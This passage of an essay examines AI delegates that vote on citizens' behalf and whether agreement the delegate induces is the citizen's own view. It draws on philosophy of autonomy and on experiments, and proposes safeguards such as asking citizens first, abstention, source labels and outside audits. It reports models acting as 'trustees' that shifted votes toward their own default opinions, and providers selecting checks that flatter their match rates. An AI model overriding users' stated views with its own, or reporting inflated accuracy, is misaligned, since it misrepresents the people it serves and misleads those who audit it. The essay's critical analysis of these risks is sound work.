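The simplest answer is that a delegate represents Maria if it votes for the view she held before it told her anything. The Stanford class used this standard when it compared delegates' votes with answers from a week earlier. The standard also fits the common democratic idea that representatives should respond to what their constituents want. The political scientist Lisa Disch calls this the "bedrock norm". According to Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), Disch thinks it rests on the overlooked assumption that citizens settle their preferences before they have any contact with political institutions.

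Maria had never thought about AI assistants and fraud, so she had no earlier view for the delegate to match.

A defender of this standard could appeal to the view the citizen would have formed without the delegate, since that is what independent agreement means. But she might have thought about the question for five minutes, discussed it with her sister, or read about a fraud case in the newspaper, and these could have led her to different answers. Her general values don't decide between the answers, since they support both. There may be no single view she would have formed, just some probability that she would have reached each answer.

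The standard also seems to reject changes of mind made for good reasons. If the email had told Maria something true and important that she didn't know, her new view would still fail the standard because it wouldn't match her old one. Carroll and colleagues described this lock-in problem for systems that keep serving a person's initial preferences.

This second objection has a good reply. The standard can allow Maria to change her mind, and her delegate to vote differently once she has. It only prevents the delegate from taking credit for having represented her all along. If she would have said no on the morning of the vote, the delegate's yes was a mistake at the time, even if she later finds it sensible.

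### A view she endorses on reflection

Other philosophers care less about where an attitude came from than about what the person thinks of it now. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An unwilling addict wants a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. Frankfurt says such an addict can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own" (quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College). He contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

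Frankfurt was writing about desires, so applying his account to opinions about a law extends it. Maria would have to ask herself whether she wants her anger about fraud to decide this question. If she thinks about it and is content to let it, her yes is her own, even though the thought came from the email. This explains why nobody objects when a student takes a view from a teacher and comes to endorse it. By the same test, a citizen hasn't made a view her own if she agrees with each email as it arrives and has no opinion about which of her values should count. Some people who wrote with an opinionated assistant came close to this when they kept its suggestions only because they couldn't see anything wrong with them.

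But the influence may affect the reflection too. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination or manipulation may have produced those desires as well. Maria's email is a mild example. Besides reporting a vote, it describes her as someone who believes fraud too often goes unpunished. If she comes to see herself mainly in that way, she'll judge the vote by a standard that the email helped to set. Asking whether she endorses that standard raises the same doubt one level up.

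Frankfurt revised the account several times to stop this regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* mentions two of the revisions. He first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments", and later to a person's satisfaction with their motives, which means feeling no restlessness about those motives or resistance to them. Satisfaction ends the regress because it needs no further level of approval.

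It may end too soon, though. Most of the Swedish voters who received altered answers accepted and defended at least some of them without visible unease. If satisfaction is enough, those opinions became their own within minutes, even though a sticker had been used to change their answers. A defender could reply that the voters had hardly reflected and would have become uneasy with time. Many of the altered opinions in the later experiments did fade within a week, but some didn't.

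### A history she could accept

Christman's answer brings the past back in, without requiring that the view come from nowhere. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions of the 1991 account. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance; and
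3. her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A later version, which Christman sets out in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, depends instead on how she would feel about the attitude itself if she knew how she had acquired it. Someone may be devoted to a revolutionary cause only because kidnappers tortured her, which she no longer remembers. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her devotion isn't autonomous. Someone else may think her upbringing was too strict and still be happy with the character it gave her. Alienation, which is stronger than regret or mixed feelings, would count against the attitude. An alienated person wants to reject the attitude, feels it as a constraint and tries to resist its effects.

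The two versions can give different results for a view taken from a delegate. Suppose Maria learns that the platform tried several emails and sent her the one that had won the most approval from other citizens. She might well have resisted that process had she known about it, so her view fails the 1991 conditions. But if she says that she dislikes the platform's methods and still thinks assistants should report fraud, her view passes the later test.

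Maria might care more about other parts of the history, such as the chance that her delegate would have voted no if the platform had run it again. If she said yes because she assumed the vote followed from her values, learning that the delegate was almost as likely to vote no could make her drop the view. A platform could tell citizens such things and see whether they keep their opinions, although the result might depend on how the platform told them and on their mood that day.

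People are also poor judges of themselves. Christman reviews a good deal of evidence for this, including people's tendency to misidentify the causes of their own behaviour and to dismiss unflattering information. One illustration is Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but tells himself, whenever he reflects on it, that he feels only a friend's concern. If reflection can be that wrong, it's unclear why it should decide which views are a person's own.

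Christman's reply distinguishes two reasons for letting people speak for themselves. One is that they know best what they value, which is often false. The other is that their values are theirs to adopt, so nobody else, however well informed, can make that commitment for them. Christman thinks legitimate government depends mainly on the second. A delegate might one day predict what Maria will say better than she can, which would weaken the first reason but not the second, because predicting that she will endorse a rule is different from her endorsing it.

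Some liberals would disagree. In the tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the state exists to serve interests that people already have, and their votes are useful as information about those interests. On that view, an accurate delegate could speak for Maria as well as she could, and perhaps better. Christman prefers the tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, in which the state gets its authority from citizens' own endorsement.

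### When the only available option starts to look good

The hardest case for a historical account comes from the philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they were sour anyway. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting what it can't get, without noticing the change or learning anything about the grapes.

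Delegates could produce such preferences without persuading anyone. Suppose Maria would have voted no, but learns after the ballot has closed that her delegate voted yes. She may decide that yes was probably right, because that is more comfortable than staying annoyed. If she could still change the vote, but only by finding her password and filling in a form, the effect might be similar but weaker.

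This is difficult for Christman's account because the process that changes the citizen's view can also remove any wish to reject it. If someone explains the whole history to her, she may say she's happy with how things turned out. The same problem comes up in a much more serious form with people who have adjusted to poverty or oppression and say they are content.

Christman can reply that reflection doesn't count if something has fixed its result in advance. The examples are drugs, torture, intimidation and an education that leaves people little chance to question what they were taught. Those conditions would cover many cases of oppression, but a closed ballot is unlike any of them, and Maria remains free to think whatever she likes.

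Elster's contrast between adaptation and learning is more useful. Someone who has learned something normally keeps the new view when the old options return, while someone who has only adapted tends to go back to the old one. A platform could test for this by reopening the ballot for some citizens and making yes and no equally easy to choose. If Maria then picks no, her contentment was probably an adaptation. We would learn less from a yes, because a preference can become a habit and outlast the conditions that created it.

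### Representatives who help to form opinion

In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) rejects the idea that representatives should reproduce views that exist before they get involved. Political scientists expect governments to respond to citizens' preferences, but they also find that those preferences depend on context. Disch argues that the problem is this expectation rather than citizens' competence, because politicians, parties and movements help to create the groups and opinions they then represent. For example, people with asthma who live beside a motorway may not think of themselves as having a common interest until someone organizes them.

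Research on how people answer questions supports part of this. In one experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a big prize. Many chose the first bet but asked for more money to give up the second. Psychologists say that people construct such preferences when asked for them, and neither answer looks like a report of a ranking they already had. In a study of AI tools for finding agreement, Revel and Pénigaud likewise emphasize that the decision-making context shapes preferences and that measurement methods seldom capture them objectively.

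If this is right, "What did Maria think before the email?" may be a bad question, because any way of asking it would have helped produce the answer. It would also be odd to want a representative who never affects anyone's opinion. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch says that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. A creative representative may do things for people that they hadn't imagined. In Fell's study, an agent did something like this on a small scale when it helped a man see what he really disliked about automated appliances.

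The obvious worry is that if a delegate may help create the view it claims to represent, then any delegate that persuades its citizen has represented her perfectly, and nothing would count as misrepresentation. On Disch's own account, the political environment that enables people to form preferences also exposes them to manipulation by elites, which makes the worry more pressing.

In response, Disch judges the whole system of representation by its "reflexivity", which is roughly how far it brings out objections from the people it represents, including objections they haven't yet put into words. When a politician claims to speak for bakery workers, rivals dispute the claim, journalists ask questions, and the workers can answer back in public.

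Maria's delegate has none of these around it. It writes to her privately and in her own name, and no rival delegate tells her that she cares more about private messages. Thousands of other citizens may have delegates that run on the same language model and lean the same way. By Disch's standard, a platform could therefore do badly even if its delegates had changed nobody's mind. It could also do well after its delegates had changed many people's minds, as long as citizens kept meeting objections and acting on them.

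This standard works better for judging platforms than for judging one citizen's delegate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* observes that representation always leaves out some opinions and interests, so Maria's email doesn't misrepresent her just by leaving out private messages. But if her delegate said she has no objection to employers reading them, that would be false no matter how much debate surrounded it, because she has said the opposite. Even if people construct many of their views when asked, they have also stated some plainly, and a delegate can get those wrong.

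### Changing one's mind with other people

One might expect deliberative democrats to welcome a delegate that changes minds by giving reasons, because they hold that democratic decisions get their authority partly from citizens exchanging reasons about proposals and taking one another's arguments seriously. On this view, a vote that only records what everyone thought beforehand is a missed opportunity for that discussion.

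Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that AI representatives remove what makes changes of view valuable. They first criticize projects that train models to stand in for people for treating preferences as static, because the projects rely on an initial survey and don't let anyone update their answers. They think designers could fix this by consulting people repeatedly. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that citizens never meet the people who disagree with them. Lazar and Manuali believe that seeing a question from an opponent's point of view, and adjusting one's position as a result, is valuable in itself, even apart from any improvement it may make to the decision. It also gives the losing side a reason to accept the result.

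Maria's email gives her a reason, but her delegate is only repeating one she already held, and no other person took part in the exchange. If she had argued with a clerk whose employer once reported him on a false suspicion, she might have reached the same view, but she would also have understood how it could harm someone else.

Pressly (2026), in the draft paper *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, argues that even an AI system that deliberates at least as well as people do could not be a partner in democratic deliberation. The paper's example is "Citibot", an imagined publicly owned system that is patient and knowledgeable and can make sense of a rambling, angry speech. Two citizens can each imagine having been born in the other's position, and both must live under the law they are arguing about, whereas Citibot can't break that law and be punished for it. A citizen can also close the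 app when it annoys her, but she still has to live alongside a neighbour who disagrees with her.

Pressly discusses AI systems that citizens talk to, not systems that speak for them, but most of the argument also applies to delegates. It may be stronger for delegates that deliberate with one another, as they do on Habermolt, because a citizen there can miss the whole exchange and just read a summary at the end of the week.

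Pressly also expects longer-term effects. People who get used to tireless and well-informed AI systems may lose patience with fellow citizens who are neither, and may get worse at weighing arguments for themselves. Pressly supports the second concern with a study in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. Applying that result to politics is a guess, as Pressly more or less accepts.

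The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes between collecting citizens' preferences and forming citizens. Athens could have left most business to a few administrators, who would have worked faster, but its assemblies, councils and juries taught participants how to govern. Tocqueville made a similar case for American juries, though he thought them slower than judges and more prone to legal error. According to the essay, someone who has practised forming and revising her views with her peers judges political questions better than someone whose preferences a model has collected. If so, a delegate could match Maria on every ballot and still leave her a worse judge of political questions than she would have been without it.

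All three criticisms compare delegates with citizens who deliberate, but most citizens don't deliberate. Few investors took part even in Vanguard's pilot, which only asked them to choose a voting policy. Lazar and Manuali themselves doubt that a shortage of moderators is what holds deliberation back, since most voters are unwilling to spend the time. Athens is also an awkward model, because by the essay's own figures only about 30,000 of its 250,000 to 300,000 residents had political rights. If Maria would otherwise ignore the ballot, an email that makes her think about it for two minutes could be an improvement.

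The critics could answer that the alternative won't stay the same, because some of the people who now go to meetings will stop if delegates make taking part in person look like a waste of time. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

### Should a delegate follow opinions or use judgment?

So far, Maria's delegate has tried to vote as she would. Representatives have often claimed a larger role. In a speech to Bristol's voters in 1774, Edmund Burke argued that a member of parliament should give them his own judgment as well as his hard work, and that he would betray them if he gave up that judgment for their opinion. Political theorists call a representative who follows constituents' opinions a delegate, and one who follows his own judgment of what is best a trustee. Despite its name, a personal AI delegate could do either.

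Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two with language models. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented Americans, and four models then voted on each one's behalf. In one condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the other, it judged what would be best for them. In one version of this second condition, the model scored the effects of a yes and of a no on the person's life from 0 to 100, for each of six five-year periods. The researchers then calculated a total for each option,

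U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the future more weight. The vote went to the option with the higher total.

Suppose a model gives Maria's no a score of 60 in every period, and her yes a score of 40 in the first period and 70 in every later one. With α = 1, yes wins 390 to 360, but with α = 0.5, no wins about 118 to 108. Her vote would depend on scores the model made up and a weight the developers chose.

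When the models judged people's long-term interests, their votes on 15 contested policies moved towards their own defaults, the answers they gave when they weren't voting for anyone in particular. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, and by less for two smaller models. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The difference between the two conditions was greatest for Republican and low-income profiles.

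The models also voted on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. The long-term judgments moved these votes towards the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a potential benefit of the trustee approach. But every model's default already matched the experts' views, so the result doesn't show that the models were reasoning from expert knowledge about each person's interests. They may have moved towards their defaults again. Because the voters were invented, it's also impossible to check whether any of these votes would have been good for anyone.

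A delegate that uses judgment would make induced agreement both more common and harder to object to. In the immigration example, delegates vote yes for about 33 more voters in every 100 than the models predicted would vote yes themselves. If 30% of those 33 adopted their delegate's position after seeing it, about ten people in every 100 would change their view to match the model's. Burke might have considered this a success, since a trustee hopes constituents will eventually see the point. Judged by the views those ten people held before they saw their delegate's position, the delegates would have voted wrongly for them, and the record would no longer show it.

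### Three versions of Maria

The four standards are easier to compare using three hypothetical versions of Maria, all of whom now say that AI assistants should report suspected fraud.

One citizen copies her delegate's vote. She would have said no that morning, but then she saw that her delegate had voted yes. She has said yes ever since, though she can't explain why.

Another person, who would also have said no, is convinced. After reading the email, she argued with a colleague who worried about assistants searching through people's messages. She decided that an assistant should report only what a user tells it directly, and she can defend that position.

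The last person had no view that morning. She read the email and agreed with it, but without it she would have reached the same answer, for much the same reasons, after thinking for an evening.

| Standard | Copies the vote | Is convinced | Would have got there alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| View held before exposure | Not her own | Not her own | No earlier view to match, but her own if the view she would have formed counts |
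| Endorsement on reflection | Her own only if she endorses following her delegate | Her own | Her own, if she stands behind it when she reflects |
| Acceptable history | Probably not her own, if she assumed that the vote followed from her values | Her own, unless the history would make her reject it | Her own |
| Representation open to objections | Poor, because she has met no objection | Good, because she met one and answered it | Poor, unless she has met objections elsewhere |

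If Maria copies her delegate's view, she doesn't clearly pass any of the four. The best argument in her favor is that she may have chosen to defer. Many philosophers accept that an autonomous person can decide to follow others, and a busy bookkeeper could reasonably leave some votes to her delegate, as she might follow her union's recommendation. The decision to defer would then be hers, but if someone asked what she thinks about fraud reporting, she could honestly say only that she goes along with her delegate. Deferring to a delegate is also somewhat circular, because the delegate is supposed to get its position from her, whereas a union has its own.

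The case where Maria is convinced causes the sharpest disagreement, but much of it disappears once we separate whether the delegate represented her when it voted from whether her present view is her own. The delegate did not represent her, because she would have said no at the time. Her present view is her own, or very probably is, by three of the four standards. The platform's match rate conflates the two questions by using her present view to grade an earlier vote. Deliberative democrats would probably be happiest with this case, though they would credit her colleague rather than the email.

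Only the Maria who would have reached the view alone agrees independently, but she isn't the best case by every standard. Someone who follows Disch would want to know whether she has ever heard the other side. Independence isn't always enough for Frankfurt or Christman either. A citizen may have opposed every new regulation since childhood because her father did, and might disown the habit if she examined it.

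The standards can therefore give quite different figures for the same platform. In the earlier example, delegates matched 60 of 100 citizens without exposure and 72 after it. Suppose that five of the 12 who changed their minds were convinced and seven copied the vote, a split that the opposing-case test could roughly estimate. Independent agreement, measured against the views citizens held before exposure, is 60%. Adding the five who were convinced brings the figure to 65%. If six of the original 60 hold their view only from a habit they would disown, subtracting them leaves genuine agreement in Christman's sense at 59%, 13 points below the match rate.

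## Can the effect be reduced while people can still see what is said for them?

A platform could prevent induced agreement entirely by never showing citizens what their delegates say. But then Maria would never learn that her delegate had voted to make AI assistants report fraud, so she couldn't object. If she sees the vote, she can correct it, but seeing it may also lead her to agree with a position she would otherwise have rejected.

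Habermolt prioritises openness by letting users inspect and edit their delegate's memory, opinions and rankings at any time. Low and colleagues point out that a change to the memory affects the delegate's behaviour in every discussion. But few users revise anything, so they face the risk of influence while correcting little.

One compromise would be to publish each vote on a page that citizens can visit, instead of emailing it to them. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one experiment, 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person and could press a key to see an AI system's verdict, which they did in about 27% of cases. Participants followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they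 were unsure. If citizens behave the same way, a page of votes would influence fewer people, but mainly those without a settled view, and fewer people would notice mistakes.

Warnings are easy to add, but they made no reliable difference in the writing experiments. To reduce the effect, a platform therefore has to change what citizens see or when they see it.

### Asking for the citizen's answer first

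If the platform asks Maria what she thinks before she sees the vote, the vote can't influence her answer. Answering first may also make her harder to sway. In survey experiments, asking people for their views first weakened the effect of new information by about 20%.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they rely on an AI system. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI system made suggestions, which were right three times out of four. Some participants saw them immediately, while others had to request them, wait for them or make their own choice first. When the system was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they didn't.

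On the same meals, people without any AI system picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. This fell to 8% with immediate suggestions and 27% with the other designs, which prevented a little under half of the drop. Those designs did not differ significantly from one another. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a review of such research, cites a study in which the order made no difference to accuracy.

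Seeing a machine's verdict can change people's answers even when they answer first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI system. In the case where the system was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who saw its verdict first. But once the first group had seen the verdict and could change their answers, only 43% were right. Of these 74 people, 10 now agreed with the system and 32 chose the middle option, so its mistake seems to have left more people doubtful than convinced. In a second experiment with 260 people, those who judged first again did no better than the others after seeing the system's mistakes.

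In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 86 people the AI system's verdict only when it contradicted the answer they had just given. Participants switched 44% of the time. They kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the system was wrong, but kept an incorrect one only 41% of the time when it was right. However, when a participant and the system made the same mistake, nothing prompted the participant to reconsider. These shared mistakes made up 1.9% of all cases, compared with 0.9% in which people switched to a wrong verdict.

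A delegate platform could likewise email Maria only when her answer differs from her delegate's vote. This would save time for citizens who agree, but it wouldn't lower the adoption rate by itself, because everyone who disagrees would still see the vote.

Experts may be harder to persuade once they have answered. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of dogs. Those who saw an AI system's findings from the start reported 71% of the abnormalities it flagged, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own diagnosis first. The second group then revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the system disagreed. They also agreed with the system less when it was right, and found it less useful. Maria might keep an answer she gave in ten seconds, even after reading a good reason to change it.

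The radiologists who answered first took no longer overall, but they had to examine the X-rays anyway. If Maria had to answer every question first, she would lose most of the time that her delegate saves her. Users also tend to dislike such requirements. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that people often considered the designs that best reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own response first found it too much effort, and they relied on the AI system more once they no longer had to write one. The paper recommends requiring a response only when the system isn't highly confident.

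Early answers could also help someone persuade Maria. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) warns that asking for people's initial positions reveals whose views could shift the most, which makes the answers "a persuasion asset".

### Showing how unsure the delegate is

The email could present the vote less firmly, for instance by saying that the delegate was unsure but leaned towards yes. The closest evidence comes from the 2019 experiments on rating displays. Adomavicius and colleagues used seven formats to show people a system's predicted ratings for jokes, after raising or lowering some of the predictions by one star. The table shows the gap between people's ratings after raised and lowered predictions, measured relative to the system's real predictions.

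| How the prediction appeared | Gap in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars and a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Two options, such as thumbs up or down | 0.45 |

No format removed the effect, and making a number vaguer barely helped. Graphics and two-option displays reduced the gap by around 40%, but only the vague graphic and the two-option display were significantly better than the precise number after the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, says in Goizueta Business School's *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* that less specific numbers also reduced the bias considerably, but these figures don't support that.

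In a second experiment, graphics had no reliable advantage over numbers, but the gap was about 0.22 stars larger when people answered in the same format as the prediction. Delegate platforms create this match when they report a yes or no and then ask for a yes or no. A platform could instead ask Maria to describe her view in a sentence, but it would have to convert that sentence into a vote to calculate a match rate, and it might misread her.

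Replacing "yes" with "55% likely to say yes" could backfire, because precise numbers influenced people's ratings most. But the number would also show Maria that her delegate was almost guessing, which might make her follow it less, as people did with a recommender when they heard it was an early test version. No experiment seems to have tested which effect is stronger for delegates. A plain sentence such as "this was close to a guess" might be safer, though it would be less exact and could make Maria trust a good delegate too little.

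### Adding the case for the other side

Maria's email could also mention her objection to employers reading private messages and give the best argument for voting no. That objection is already in the memory, so the platform could do this with little extra work. Maria would have more to read, but she would learn that her delegate had to choose between two of her values.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a process that asks people for their own perspectives before showing them other people's. An AI system first interviews participants. They then vote on a proposal, see where they stand, and explore others' perspectives, including three required profiles, before reaching a decision page.

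No experiment seems to have tested whether citizens adopt their delegate's position less often when they see the opposing case beside it. A balanced email would probably have less influence than a one-sided one, but balance is hard to achieve. The same language model would probably write both cases, and might write a better one for the side it favours. When a question has more than two answers, someone must also decide which ones to include.

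Citizens could choose for themselves what to ask, but the platform can still influence them. In *AI-Voyager* (2026), people used a tool for exploring proposed AI laws and felt that their final judgments were their own, but the questions the tool suggested influenced which issues they looked into. One participant followed a suggestion to ask what happens to people's data after 60 days under a chatbot privacy bill. Another said they would choose their questions more deliberately if they were really taking part in the decision.

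Giving reasons has another drawback, summarized in the title of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025). Maria knows things that her delegate doesn't, such as how she felt when her employer read the staff's emails, and a polished argument might make her less likely to bring them up. With a short list of the memory lines on each side, she could check the vote without reading an argument for it.

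### Letting the delegate abstain

Abstaining would reduce a delegate's influence most on new questions. In the earlier example where half the questions were new, exposure raised the match rate from 60% to 76%. If the delegates abstained on the new half, exposure would raise the match rate on the other half only from 80% to 82%.

The drawback is that citizens must answer half the questions themselves or go without a vote on them. Leaving that many to them may be realistic. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a digital twin that answered survey questions for a person only when its confidence exceeded 75%. It answered 51% of them and left the rest to the person. Its answers were still off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. The paper describes this as highly accurate, but one point can separate mild support from no opinion.

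A delegate's confidence may also come from the language model's default answer rather than from information about its user's views. Habermolt's delegates already stay out of discussions when they judge their memory insufficient, but almost all of those whose opinions began with the same four words had substantial memories, and they may still have relied on the default answer. A platform could check for this by running the delegate again with an empty memory. If it still votes yes as consistently, the citizen's own views may have had little effect on the vote.

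Abstention would also give more votes to citizens who have told their delegates more about themselves. People with time for long interviews would gain influence relative to people without it, whom delegates are supposed to help.

### Labelling the views in a delegate's memory

None of these measures stops the memory from storing an adopted view as if the citizen had always held it. To prevent that, the platform could label each view as stated by the citizen before exposure, stated by the citizen after exposure, or inferred by the delegate. Only views stated before exposure would count in a fidelity check.

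In Maria's memory, the lines about fraud and private messages would count as views stated before exposure. Her delegate's guess that she wants AI assistants to report fraud would count as inferred. When she agrees a month later, the platform would store her answer as a view stated after exposure, with a link to the email. It would not record a match, because it has no earlier answer to compare with the vote.

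When the ballot about the bank's AI system opens, the delegate would have a record that Maria's support for reporting fraud followed its email. It could give that support less weight and look again at her objection to reading private messages. Even if the platform asks Maria about the bank before showing her the new vote, her answer shouldn't count as a view stated before exposure, because she has already read the email about fraud. The platform therefore has to decide which votes are related and record which of them she has seen. After a few years, an active citizen might have few views on fraud or privacy that still count as stated before exposure. Random withholding would preserve some of these views.

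Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop in *Cognitive Digital Twins*. In their hypothetical example, a team lead's AI double predicts that she prefers conciliatory language and rewrites her replies to match, and those replies then become data about her. They recommend logging where data came from, how uncertain the system was and what people approved, but they have not tested this.

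Labels would keep the score from rising when people adopt their delegate's position. If the platform in the example of 100 citizens had asked everyone first, it would still report a match rate of 60% after 12 people had done so, instead of 72%. It could also ask only a sample of citizens. With 1,000 randomly chosen early answers, one from each of 1,000 citizens, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But 20 answers from Maria would leave a margin of about 21 points, so this method measures a platform's match rate much more precisely than her delegate's.

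Survey researchers already use a similar division. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes methods that treat people's answers as the standard and use a sample of them to correct a model's predictions. It also cautions that a correction worked out on one group may not fit another. Citizens who volunteer early answers may be easier to predict than those who ignore the request. Influenced answers can instead be corrected afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues) attempts this with an algorithm that adjusts users' ratings. A label requires fewer assumptions because it leaves the citizen's answer unchanged.

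The main drawback arises when Maria has changed her mind for good reasons. Suppose she argued with a colleague and can now defend her yes. Her view still gets the same label as one she had simply copied. If her delegate ignored views with that label, it would keep voting for a position she no longer holds.

The platform can avoid this by letting the delegate vote according to Maria's latest view while leaving that view out of the score. But a view she copied from the delegate could then guide later votes too. Before relying on such a view for a new question, the platform could show Maria the opposing case and ask her again, though this would take more of her time. Developers would also have to train delegates on more than the answers that count in the score. Otherwise, the delegates would learn to predict what citizens thought before they knew much about the question.

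### Who should run the checks?

A provider that sells delegates benefits from reporting a high match rate, and most of these measures would lower it. Abstention would raise it, because the provider could leave out the hardest questions. Any published match rate should therefore come with the share of questions on which delegates abstained.

Whoever runs a check chooses the questions and when to ask them. Anthis and colleagues wrote the questions about their own system's accuracy, and Habermolt's language model picks the action at the top of its weekly email. Neither choice suggests bad faith, but a company competing for customers would have a stronger reason to choose a check that makes its product look good.

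Agudo and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor or committee should examine disagreements between people and AI systems. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that a third party can help when a question has a right answer. In its method, a person and an AI system judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Across ten datasets, on subjects such as medical diagnosis and misinformation, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI system's advice. It required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the subject.

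Only Maria can settle a disagreement about what she thinks, so an outside checker should control the procedure and leave the answer to her. The checker could choose citizens and questions at random, collect answers before the vote, and keep them from the provider until the delegate's prediction is on record. Withholding Maria's answer would also stop the provider from using it to work out how to persuade her before the vote. If she has answered, the platform should cast her answer as her vote and use the delegate's prediction only for the score. But someone would have to pay the checker, and citizens would have to trust another organization with their political views.

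### Which measures can be combined?

Abstention and asking first work well together, because the platform can save its questions for cases in which the delegate knows too little. It would still need to ask a few randomly chosen questions to score delegates, since a score based only on the hardest questions would make them look worse than they are. Source labels can be combined with every other measure. Showing both sides works less well if citizens have to visit a page to see their votes, because those who never visit it won't see the opposing case either.

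With these measures, Maria's delegate would have detected that her memory supported both answers to the fraud question, and abstained. The platform would have prompted her for her view, and she would have said she didn't have one. It could then have shown her both reasons and let her vote or abstain. The choice and wording of the reasons might still have influenced her, but there would have been no vote already cast in her name for her to agree with. On more familiar questions, her delegate would vote and send her a short notice.

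No trial has tested this combination. Its main weakness is probably that citizens must answer at least a few questions themselves, and many people would want a delegate precisely so that they don't have to.
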